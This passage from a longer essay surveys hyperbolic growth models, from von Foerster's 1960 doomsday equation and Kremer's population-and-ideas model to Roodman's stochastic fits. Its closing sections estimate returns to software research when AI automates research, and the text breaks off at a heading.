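They also claimed that earlier rulers could have made the same forecast from the data of their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The economist Javier Birchenall, who looked back at the article in *Science* in 2026, gives an example of a forecast that would have been wrong, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). An observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth since the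 beginning of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The margin of 5.5 years therefore reflects only how precisely the data determine the date if one equation holds throughout, and it leaves out the larger risk that the equation stops holding.

Run backwards, the formula gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot offered this as entertainment and conceded that the equation loses its meaning for ancestors who could not communicate.

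### Thirty years of good predictions

The table compares the curve's value at the start of each year with the actual population. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the years when the population reached one, two, four and five billion. The other populations are UN estimates.

| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
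| 1800 | 0.8 | about 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For three decades the forecast was too low. Birchenall says it consistently outperformed conventional projections, which underestimated growth even more in the 1960s and 1970s. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, lists two follow-ups in *Papers on World Population*: James Serrin's 1975 note in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 note, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1987 the population was about 7% above the curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still ahead in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it fell behind from around 1993. The actual and forecast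 populations crossed at about that time, so both are nearly right.

The growth law had failed much earlier. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to ABC News figures in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Even on Johansen and Sornette's later date for the peak, the growth rate began to fall within ten years of the article, although the equation required it to keep rising. The forecast remained accurate because the population started above the curve and in 1963 was growing faster than the curve's 1.6% a year, so the curve took thirty years to catch up. Its accuracy about population size was therefore poor evidence that the feedback was still working.

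After that the curve soon becomes impossible. It requires the population to grow by 2.5% a year in 1987 and 10% a year in 2017. In February 2026 the population would have had to double in four and a half months, which is half the length of a pregnancy.

The world population in late 2026 is about 8.3 billion, which the curve had reached by 2004. The real population passed eight billion in 2022, so it has since grown by roughly 0.9% a year, well under half the peak rate. HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026* cites the UN's projection of a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline.

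### Why the growth rate stopped rising

Populations grow faster if births rise or deaths fall, and the acceleration before 1960 came mostly from falling deaths. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that better nutrition and medicine had kept more children alive. That process has a limit, because once nearly all children survive, few child deaths are left to prevent. The birth rate has a limit too. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the research institute IIASA near Vienna, argues in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that biology alone would have stopped the hyperbolic growth, so nobody should have expected the equation to work as a forecast.

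But the slowdown came long before biology could force it, because people began to have fewer children. Ediev points to surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two. The 1960 article had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, to hold the average family to just above two children, which would cut the birth rate by about half. Today's birth rate is slightly less than half the 1960 rate, but the population is still growing, partly because death rates have also fallen.

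The article doesn't deserve credit as a warning that kept its own prediction from coming true. Spears describes falling birth rates as a trend that goes back decades or longer and has reached essentially every part of the world. He thinks birth rates would probably have fallen in China and India even without their governments' coercive policies.

Birchenall argues that von Foerster treated a passing demographic phase as a universal law. To show that pessimists about low birth rates can make the same mistake, he applies Japan's natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole world and gives 5 May 3108 as the date the planet will be empty. A steady decline at that rate would still leave about two million people by then. He also cautions that rapid progress in AI may be real without leading to endless acceleration.

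### How serious was it?

The date was partly a joke, but the equation seems to have been meant seriously. Von Foerster defended the article and never admitted to a trick. Its title drew press coverage such as Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, *Time* told its readers that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and wanted to dramatise the danger of rapid growth.

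Several scientists objected to the article in print, using phrases such as "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) opened an eleven-page exchange of letters in *Science*. A second exchange followed that June, and a third, in 1962, was about the difference between projections and forecasts. The underlying disagreement was about method. Demographers worked from birth and death rates, while von Foerster's side argued that communication lets a larger population enlarge its own resources. Umpleby later compared the dispute to a scientific revolution.

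In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern goes through von Foerster's papers to find out what he had intended. MacEachern reports that von Foerster wrote all the replies himself, though they carried three names. Von Foerster mistook one joking letter for an attack and wrote a withering answer, which he had to revise hurriedly when the editor explained the joke. The article's best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", originally said they would choke.

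In 1966 von Foerster's laboratory issued his report "The Numbers of Man, Past and Future", which suggests that his interest in human demography outlasted the publicity. MacEachern's claim that he never wrote about the subject again after these defences therefore doesn't seem quite right.

Other people took the equation at face value. Textbooks of genetics, ecology and demography cited it into the 1980s, according to SciTechDaily. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary, and in 1971 the equation came up in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court. Researchers marked the predicted day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026).

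### Later fits and later dates

If the percentage growth rate is exactly proportional to population P, any two data points determine the date when the population would become infinite, because 1/P falls to zero along a straight line. After a doubling, the time left equals the time the doubling took. The round figures from Popular Science give very different dates depending on the period used.

| Period | Population (billions) | Implied blow-up |
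|---|---|---|
| 1800 to 1927 | 1 to 2 | 2054 |
| 1927 to 1974 | 2 to 4 | 2021 |
| 1974 to 1987 | 4 to 5 | 2039 |
| 1987 to 2022 | 5 to 8 | 2080 |

A fit that gives more weight to the middle of the twentieth century will therefore put the date earlier, and one that includes recent decades will put it later. The exponent can also be changed. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, kept growth proportional to the square of population (a = 2). *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explainer with an adjustable version of the curve, moves doomsday to around 2100 and replaces the exponent 0.99 with 1.17, which lowers a to about 1.85. It describes the match to the data as reasonably good. A later date and weaker feedback can offset each other over the historical period, just as different growth laws nearly coincided in the records of computing. Ancient population figures are also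 too rough to settle the choice.

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. Their range does not overlap with the one from 1960, which again suggests that such margins leave out most of the uncertainty.

Some of the other dates mark a change in the pattern of growth, not the point where population becomes infinite. In the 1990s the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza modified the hyperbola so that it stays finite. Under the original law with a = 2, the number of people added each year is proportional to 1/(T − t)². Kapitza added a constant to the denominator, equal to the square of a few decades, so the yearly increase reaches a maximum and then declines. One version of his model put that maximum in about 2007. The political scientist Rein Taagepera asked in the title of a 1976 paper whether there would be a crisis around 2005. He was also interested in when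 the pattern of growth would change, and in 1979 he published a model of how that might happen.

### Taagepera's double exponential

Sandberg gives Taagepera's equations, which link population to technology and non-renewable resources. With W for technology and resources still plentiful, they are

growth rate of W = h(P/(U + P))^m

growth rate of P = r(1 − e^(−bW^n))

U is a characteristic population size, h is the fastest rate at which technology can improve, and r is the fastest rate at which population can grow. The constants b, m and n set how strongly technology and population are linked.

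At first P is far below U and technology is primitive. More people then speed up technology in proportion to P^m, and better technology speeds up population growth in proportion to W^n. Eliminating time from the two equations gives a population growth rate of (nh/m)(P/U)^m plus a constant. If m = 1 and the constant is negligible, the growth rate is proportional to population, as in the 1960 equation.

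When P is much larger than U, additional people no longer affect the growth of technology, which is exponential at rate h. As long as technology remains far below the level at which population growth approaches its maximum, the population's growth rate is still proportional to W^n. That rate therefore grows exponentially too, and the population grows double-exponentially. Kurzweil's spending model works the same way, with spending in place of technology. The phase ends when the growth rate nears r, after which population growth is at most exponential.

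The double-exponential phase also requires that resources last. If they run short first, the population levels off and probably declines. Recycling can postpone this and prolong the hyperbolic phase, but the population may still switch very quickly from one kind of growth to another.

Taagepera's model replaces infinity with a sequence of growth laws, which is more realistic than a single equation. But in the model, better technology always raises the population growth rate unless resources limit it. Since the 1960s, technology has kept improving while population growth has slowed, mainly because people have chosen smaller families, and neither equation has a term for that choice.

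## Population and ideas: growth when knowledge feeds its own researchers

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot assumed that larger populations grow faster, but explained this only loosely, by people's ability to form coalitions. Economists later proposed a more definite feedback loop, in which a larger population produces more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. Whether the population in such a model reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how much existing knowledge increases the output of research.

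Let research input rise as a power of knowledge, R = W^η, where η is the input response. The idea production function then becomes

dW/dt = δW^(φ + λη)

so the feedback exponent is a = φ + λη. Growth blows up in finite time when this is above 1, which means that

λη > β

where β = 1 − φ is the difficulty parameter. When knowledge doubles, the extra research speeds up discovery by a factor of 2^(λη), while the next percentage gain becomes 2^β times harder. If the two factors are equal, growth is exponential.

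A blow-up can therefore occur even if ideas get harder to find, but diminishing returns raise the value that η must exceed. In Romer's equation β is zero, so any positive η is enough. If φ = 0 and λ = 1/2, a blow-up requires each doubling of knowledge to more than quadruple research input.

Growth accelerates only if η exceeds β/λ, which is about 0.2 for chip density and 3.4 for the US economy in Bloom and colleagues' data. For US growth to accelerate, a doubling of productivity would have to raise research input more than tenfold.

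### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer applies this loop to a million years of history. He assumes a fixed amount of land and takes output to be WP^(1−ℓ), where W is technology, P is population and ℓ is the share of output that goes to land. Income per person is therefore W/P^ℓ. If ℓ is 1/3, doubling the population without better technology cuts income per person by about a fifth.

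The model then adds Malthus's assumption that population grows when income is above some level and shrinks when it is below. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes the theory this way: before industrialization, better technology raised income only temporarily and eventually led to a larger population that was not much richer. If income always returns to the same level, P^ℓ must rise in proportion to W, so P rises as W^(1/ℓ) and the input response η is 1/ℓ. With ℓ = 1/3, doubling technology multiplies the population by eight.

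For ideas, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so more inventors mean faster progress for everyone:

dW/dt = gPW

Here g is research productivity per person. The growth rate of technology is gP, and the population grows 1/ℓ times as fast, which gives

dP/dt = (g/ℓ)P²

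This is the 1960 equation with an exponent of 2, now derived from assumptions about food and invention. The exponent is 4 when the equation is written for technology, W, instead of population, P, because W is the cube root of P.

The simplest version sets φ to 1, the value Jones was challenging at the time, so Kremer also let λ and φ vary. The growth rate of population is then proportional to P^(λ − ℓβ), which rises with population exactly when λη > β. The table gives several of his cases, and its last two rows use the modern US estimate in his formula.

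| Case | λ | φ | η | Population's growth rate varies as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 1 | 1 | 3 | P |
| Each invention adds a fixed amount to technology | 1 | 0 | 3 | P^0.67 |
| The same, with capital in the model | 1 | 0 | 10 | P^0.9 |
| Fitted to ancient and postwar growth together | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 | P |
| Modern US estimate | 1 | −2.4 | 3 | P^−0.13 |
| The same, with capital in the model | 1 | −2.4 | 10 | P^0.66 |

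Capital matters because people accumulate more of it as output rises, which leaves land with a share of perhaps a tenth. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even if φ is well below 1, or negative. But if land's share is a third, ideas as hard to find as in the modern United States would be just enough to stop the acceleration.

Population data alone can't separate λ from φ. With λ = 0 and φ = 4, technology would accelerate regardless of population size, and population would follow the same hyperbola. Kremer uses modern data to rule this out. Technology had roughly doubled since the war, which with φ = 4 should have multiplied its growth rate by eight, but no such increase occurred.

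Kremer argues that poor countries with huge populations don't contradict the model, because technologies cross borders and a country's own population is a poor guide to the technology it can use. Low income may also make people less inventive, but in the model better technology raises population and leaves income per person unchanged. Inventiveness per person therefore stays constant too, and total invention rises with population.

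### A million years in one regression

If technology grew independently of population, the size of the population should be unrelated to its growth rate. Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more annual growth, with a standard error of 0.026, and the intercept was almost exactly zero, as the model predicts. When he weighted long periods more heavily, the coefficient was 0.504. When he estimated the exponent on P instead of assuming it, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960.

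The next table compares the coefficient of 0.524 with growth in particular periods. The average populations up to 1970 are interpolated from Kremer's data, and the last row uses the current figures given earlier.

| Period | Average population | Growth per year | Growth implied by 0.524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 20 million | 0.037% | 0.010% |
| 1 to 1600 | 270 million | 0.073% | 0.14% |
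| 1800 to 1850 | 1.0 billion | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| 1900 to 1920 | 1.7 billion | 0.83% | 0.90% |
| 1960 to 1970 | 3.3 billion | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 0.9% | 4.3% |

The fit is very good from 1800 to 1970, but not before or after. The average population rises 13-fold between the first two rows, but the growth rate only doubles. Kremer cites these two growth rates as evidence that the acceleration began long before the industrial revolution. They support that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that the growth rate is proportional to population.

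### Five separated regions

Kremer's other test compares regions that were isolated from one another, so it doesn't need a long record of growth rates. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised sea levels and cut the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have progressed faster. The larger regions should therefore have had more advanced technology and denser populations by 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact between the two largest.

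| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | – |

The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If land area had no effect on technology, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank by technology in order of land area would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

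This is suggestive, but five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in more than population. A larger landmass also offers more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The quantitative match is also poor. Kremer chose the strength of the feedback so that the model gives the right density for the Old World, and this took a value more than six times his regression estimate. Even with that value, the Americas had over six times the predicted density. He suggests that part of the discrepancy comes from underestimating the population in 10,000 BCE and from treating sub-Saharan Africa as part of a connected Old World.

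### How the demographic transition broke the loop

In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration eventually stops itself. Income can stay constant only if population grows 1/ℓ times as fast as technology. As technology grows faster, population must also grow faster to keep pace, and it does so only if people are somewhat better off, so income rises slowly. Once income passes some level, people have fewer children as they get richer, and population growth falls. Better technology then raises incomes instead of feeding more people.

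The shift to smaller families is called the demographic transition. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures cited by the economist David Roodman. One common explanation is that technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Whatever the cause, η fell, because new knowledge no longer brought a proportional increase in researchers.

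*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives an example in which capital, population and education each have an exponent of 0.3 in the production of output, and natural resources have the remaining 0.1. If society spends a fixed share of output on research, and everything except natural resources grows in proportion to output, then output rises as W^(1/0.1), so η is 10. With λ = 1, growth blows up for any β below 10. Roodman recalculates Bloom and colleagues' US estimate with research measured in money and gets a β of 4, well below that limit.

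If population is constant and only capital and education respond, output rises as W^(1/0.4), so η is 2.5. This is below the β of 4 that allowed a blow-up before, so growth is now slower than exponential. The exponents are only illustrative, and with a β of 2 growth would be faster than exponential even without population growth. But the calculation shows how growth could have accelerated in the past and could slow now with the same β, unless machines can replace the missing researchers.

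Several economists have explained history along these lines. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) studies a model that reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise within two centuries. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) combines the demographic transition with the theory that growth comes from within the economy to explain both the acceleration of growth over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years.

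It is still puzzling that income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly stable 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Roodman points out that if population growth sustained progress, income growth should have slowed. Jones argues that more education and a growing share of people in research made up the difference. He may be right, but his explanation makes the steady growth rate look like something of a coincidence.

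### Roodman's random histories

While working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Roodman tried to extrapolate from the whole history of the world economy. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it measured the capacity to innovate better than population did. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

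Ordinary curve fitting treats the gap between the curve and each data point as an isolated error. In history, though, a plague or an early invention changes everything that comes after it. Roodman therefore added randomness to the feedback equation itself. With Y for world product,

dY = (kY^a + mY)dt + random shocks

where m is a constant rate of growth or decay from other causes. The typical size of the shocks rises as Y^((1+a)/2), which he chose because it makes the equation exactly solvable. Simulated histories from the fitted model vary enormously. In Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account of the same work, one of twenty runs explodes by 3000 BCE, and others have not done so by 5000 CE.

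He had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable, but starting from the output of 2019, the model gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that the economy never explodes. His preferred estimate of a is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date of the blow-up is 2047, give or take 16 years.

The predicted date of the blow-up depends on the data used. Starting the series a million years ago moves the median to 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the modern figures are ten years apart or annual. With annual figures, the model implies a 98% chance that the human economy of a million years ago would never take off. When the model is fitted to population alone, the predicted blow-up is in 2175. It performs badly when fitted to income per person, with the typical simulated history exploding by 6600 BCE.

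Roodman refitted the model at each date, using only earlier data, to find out when growth departed from its previous pattern. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions from data up to 1700, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. He takes this as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. But the four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

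Recent growth has been much slower than the model predicts. Without the random shocks and the constant m, an economy that will become infinite in year T grows in year t at a percentage rate of 1/((a−1)(T−t)). With T = 2047 and a = 1.55, that is about 6.5% a year in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026. The economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. The model's prediction is so high because it depends on the economy's size and not on its recent growth rate.

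The forecast date has also moved later. When Roodman ended his series in 2000 for comparison, the median blow-up year was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data delayed it by sixteen years, to 2047. With another scholar's estimates of ancient output, the series ending in 2000 gave a median of 2022, which has already passed.

Roodman reads the blow-up as a sign that an economy whose inputs all depend on its output is unstable and could either explode or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. In one simulation he added a stock of natural resources that production depletes. Output first grew explosively as before, then depleted the stock and collapsed to zero. He concludes that the range of possible futures is wide, which is easier to defend than a prediction of any particular date.

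### How much of the past is guesswork?

The evidence for long-run acceleration depends on population figures from periods with almost no censuses. In an informal write-up, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) objected that these figures are mostly guesses, some derived by assuming a growth rate. A curve fitted to them may partly reproduce the historians' assumptions.

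Kremer's table gives populations of 7, 14, 27 and 50 million for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BCE. That is close to one doubling every thousand years, a regularity that gives some reason for suspicion. The figures come from McEvedy and Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied most of the data for both Kremer and Roodman. McEvedy and Jones insist that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," but they admit that their early estimates are hypothetical.

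A widely used climate-modelling database puts the uncertainty in population estimates at 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roodman finds that researchers have largely copied and adjusted one another's numbers. That weakens one of Kremer's checks, in which he got similar results from three other data sets. Roodman also found an apparent arithmetical error in a 1984 estimate of half a million people in the early Stone Age. The assumptions behind that estimate imply almost ten million.

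Kremer had answered part of this objection in advance. A random underestimate of the population at one date makes growth after that date look too fast, so small populations appear to grow rapidly. This biases the test against his model. Filling gaps in the data by assuming constant exponential growth would also bias the test against it, since that is the hypothesis he was trying to reject. As far as he could tell, McEvedy and Jones thought of history as a series of inventions that each let population rise and then level off, which also differs from his model.

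This is a good defence of the claim that growth accelerated in some way, because no plausible error could make growth in 8000 BCE as fast as in 1960. It helps less in choosing between a smooth hyperbola and a series of jumps. Roodman raised or lowered all his early figures in line with their uncertainty, and the median blow-up date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But errors that differ from one period to the next could change the shape of the curve much more than errors that all run in the same direction.

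In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that the dispute focused too much on whether the growth rate is exactly proportional to size, which means a = 2, when his own estimate of 1.55 also leads to a blow-up. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post responding to the same dispute, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to accelerating growth. That seems fair, although the ambiguity matters a great deal for extrapolation.

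### Exponential eras and double exponentials

A few eras of ordinary exponential growth may describe the same history just as well. Hanson (2000), the economist who had criticized Yudkowsky's scenario two years earlier, modelled world product over two million years as a sum of exponentials:

Y = c₁e^(r₁t) + c₂e^(r₂t) + c₃e^(r₃t)

The three terms stand for growth through toolmaking, farming and industry. All are present from the start, but the faster-growing ones begin so small that they take much longer to become visible. Each later term eventually overtakes the one before it, which looks like a sudden revolution. No finite sum of this kind reaches infinity in finite time.

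The equation fits three revolutions partly because it has six adjustable numbers. As Roodman notes, it also implies that industrial growth was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, which is hard to believe. Hanson relied on world product estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using a relation observed between about 1850 and 1950. In such a series, faster population growth automatically raises estimated output, so the method itself creates some of the link between the size of the economy and its growth.

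A series of exponential eras could still lead to a singularity. Hanson noticed that each era was faster than the last and suggested that output in the next one might double within days. If eras continued without end, each with the same number of doublings and a doubling time shorter by the same factor, their lengths would add up to a finite total, so output would grow without limit in a finite time. Whether this happens depends on whether more eras follow, which a sum of exponentials doesn't predict.

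The population record is also compatible with a double exponential. Kremer reports that a growth rate rising exponentially with the date can replace population in his regression for some choices of the constant. He prefers population because few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over such a long period. *Footprints to Singularity* (Bystroff, 2021) fits world population from 1000 to 1970 with an exponentially increasing growth rate. Its model also includes a limit on how many people the planet can support, and predicts that population will peak within ten years of the paper's publication, about half a century before the UN's projected date.

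Even the loop between people and ideas can produce Kurzweil's law. In a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of both. The logarithms can then grow exponentially, so population and technology grow double-exponentially but remain finite at every date. Kremer built on this model and kept the Malthusian assumption that technology limits population, but rejected Lee's view that crowding forces people to adopt new technology. He made the growth rate of technology proportional to population itself, so both again reach infinity in finite time.

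## Automated research: when knowledge supplies its own researchers

The loop between people and ideas weakened when better technology stopped bringing proportionally more researchers. AI could restore it if a program can do a researcher's work. Better software would then provide more researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, so research input (R) would again rise with knowledge (W).

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) splits the loop into two steps. As AI systems get better at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems. A software improvement can spread to all existing chips at once, whereas each new chip in the older loop through chip-design tools needs a factory, and the machine researchers in Solomonoff's 1985 model cost money.

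### More research from the same chips

Let W be the state of AI software, and suppose a fixed number of chips supplies automated research in proportion to W^η. The condition for a finite-time blow-up is then the same as for population, λη > β.

Suppose β = 1 and λη = 1.2. The feedback exponent is then 1.2, and each doubling of W takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so W becomes infinite after about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. If λη = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and W never becomes infinite. A thousandfold improvement takes 5.8 times as long as the first doubling when λη = 1.2, and 20 times as long when λη = 0.8.

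In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. With λη = 0.8, progress slows down even when machines do all the research.

The ratio λη/β is more useful than its parts because, unlike η and β, it does not depend on the units of W. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and researchers usually call it the returns to software research. When it is above 1, each doubling of research produces more than enough automated labour to carry out the next.

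### Tasks left to people

All this assumes that AI does every part of research. Aghion, Jones and Jones asked in 2017 what happens when machines take over only some of it. They divide the production of ideas into many tasks and treat the tasks as complements, so that plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. As machines multiply, the tasks left to people limit how fast new ideas are produced.

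Let h be the share of tasks that only people can do and L the number of human researchers. However many machines there are, research input cannot exceed

L / h^(1/(1−σ))

σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is 0 if research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and it approaches 1 as tasks become easier to trade off. If machines do 90% of the tasks and σ = 0, the limit is ten times the original research input, because the same people now concentrate on a tenth of the work. If σ = 0.61, a value used in some models of AI automation, the limit is about 370 times the original. The last 10% of tasks therefore limits research much less if other tasks can substitute for them even modestly.

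Further automation raises the limit. If it lowers h by a constant percentage each year, the limit rises by a constant percentage, as though the research staff were growing. Aghion and colleagues find that knowledge then grows exponentially, faster than it would with the same people and no new automation, but does not blow up. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a similar argument in a 2026 paper whose title includes the phrase "weak links tame the growth explosion".

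If machines do every task, there is no such limit. With λ = 1 and η = 1, any φ above zero then produces a blow-up. Moving from 99% to 100% automation can therefore seem to change the growth law. But this depends on treating the pace of automation as exogenous, and AI research improves the same systems that do the research.

### More researchers or abler ones

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the pace of automation depend on knowledge. He objects to models that add up all human and AI researchers into a single quantity. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

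He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is the amount of research a chip supplies on tasks that AI can already do, and it rises as W^η. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and the share left to people falls as W^(−μ). Research input then has two limits. It cannot grow faster in the long run than the supply of automated labour, W^η, or than the human bottleneck allows, W^(μ/(1−σ)). A blow-up requires both limits to rise fast enough:

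λη > β and λμ/(1−σ) > β

If efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date, even though people still do some of the work at every date before it. If only efficiency does, human labour ends up limiting the pace of research, and if only capability does, a fixed supply of machine labour is divided among more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability using the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. If a system can do all tasks shorter than its horizon, the distribution of task lengths determines how much research a longer horizon automates. Tadepalli fits a Pareto tail to METR's 96 tasks, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work left to people.

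The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth (in logarithms) to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45, well above the required 1, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate stays above 1 if tasks are not substitutable at all (1.35) or if the tail is as thick as his range allows (1.38), but it falls to 0.54 if both are true. METR's tasks are also mostly software and research exercises with a clear end, so their lengths may be a poor guide to the months-long projects that matter most here.

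The efficiency returns are only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges he considered plausible, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and learning its rate of progress would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

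### Returns to software research

If efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, the returns to software research equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 natural-log units a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold).

He compares his result with several others. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, compared doubling times in several fields with the growth of research input. In a second Forethought report that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden made an estimate based on computer vision. Erdil and colleagues had used computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated returns for language models and for vision in a 2025 piece for Epoch AI.

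The last two columns of the table show what the central estimates would imply if AI took over all research while efficiency was growing 2.5-fold a year, with λ = 1 and no new chips.

| Estimate | Central | Range | Each doubling of efficiency takes, relative to the last | Blow-up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | – | 1 to 4 | – | – |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 | 6.5 years |
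| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 | never |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 | 2.3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 | 5.3 years |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 | 17 years |

Returns of 1.2 give 0.89 here and 0.87 in the earlier example because the table counts doublings of efficiency, W^η, instead of W.

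Four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1, so the data are consistent with growth either speeding up or slowing down. Returns just above 1 would hardly be noticeable, since at 1.07 the doubling time of efficiency would fall from nine months to about seven over the first five doublings. If λ were 1/2, every date in the last column would be twice as far away. As with chips and the whole economy, λ can't be determined from growth rates alone, so even a precise estimate of the returns wouldn't determine how fast an explosion would be.

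Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. In Tadepalli's main source, the estimate is based on the falling price of using openly available models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, it is 3.2-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months.

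Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model, and only a factor of 2.6, or 9% a year, was independent of size. If only that smaller gain counted, the returns would be about 0.1.

Research input, R, is uncertain too. Laboratories have bought computing power for experiments at least as fast as they have hired people, so counting staff alone probably understates it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input has tripled each year. Dividing Tadepalli's growth rate for efficiency by that rate gives returns of 0.84 instead of 1.07.

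### Is the loop strong enough yet?

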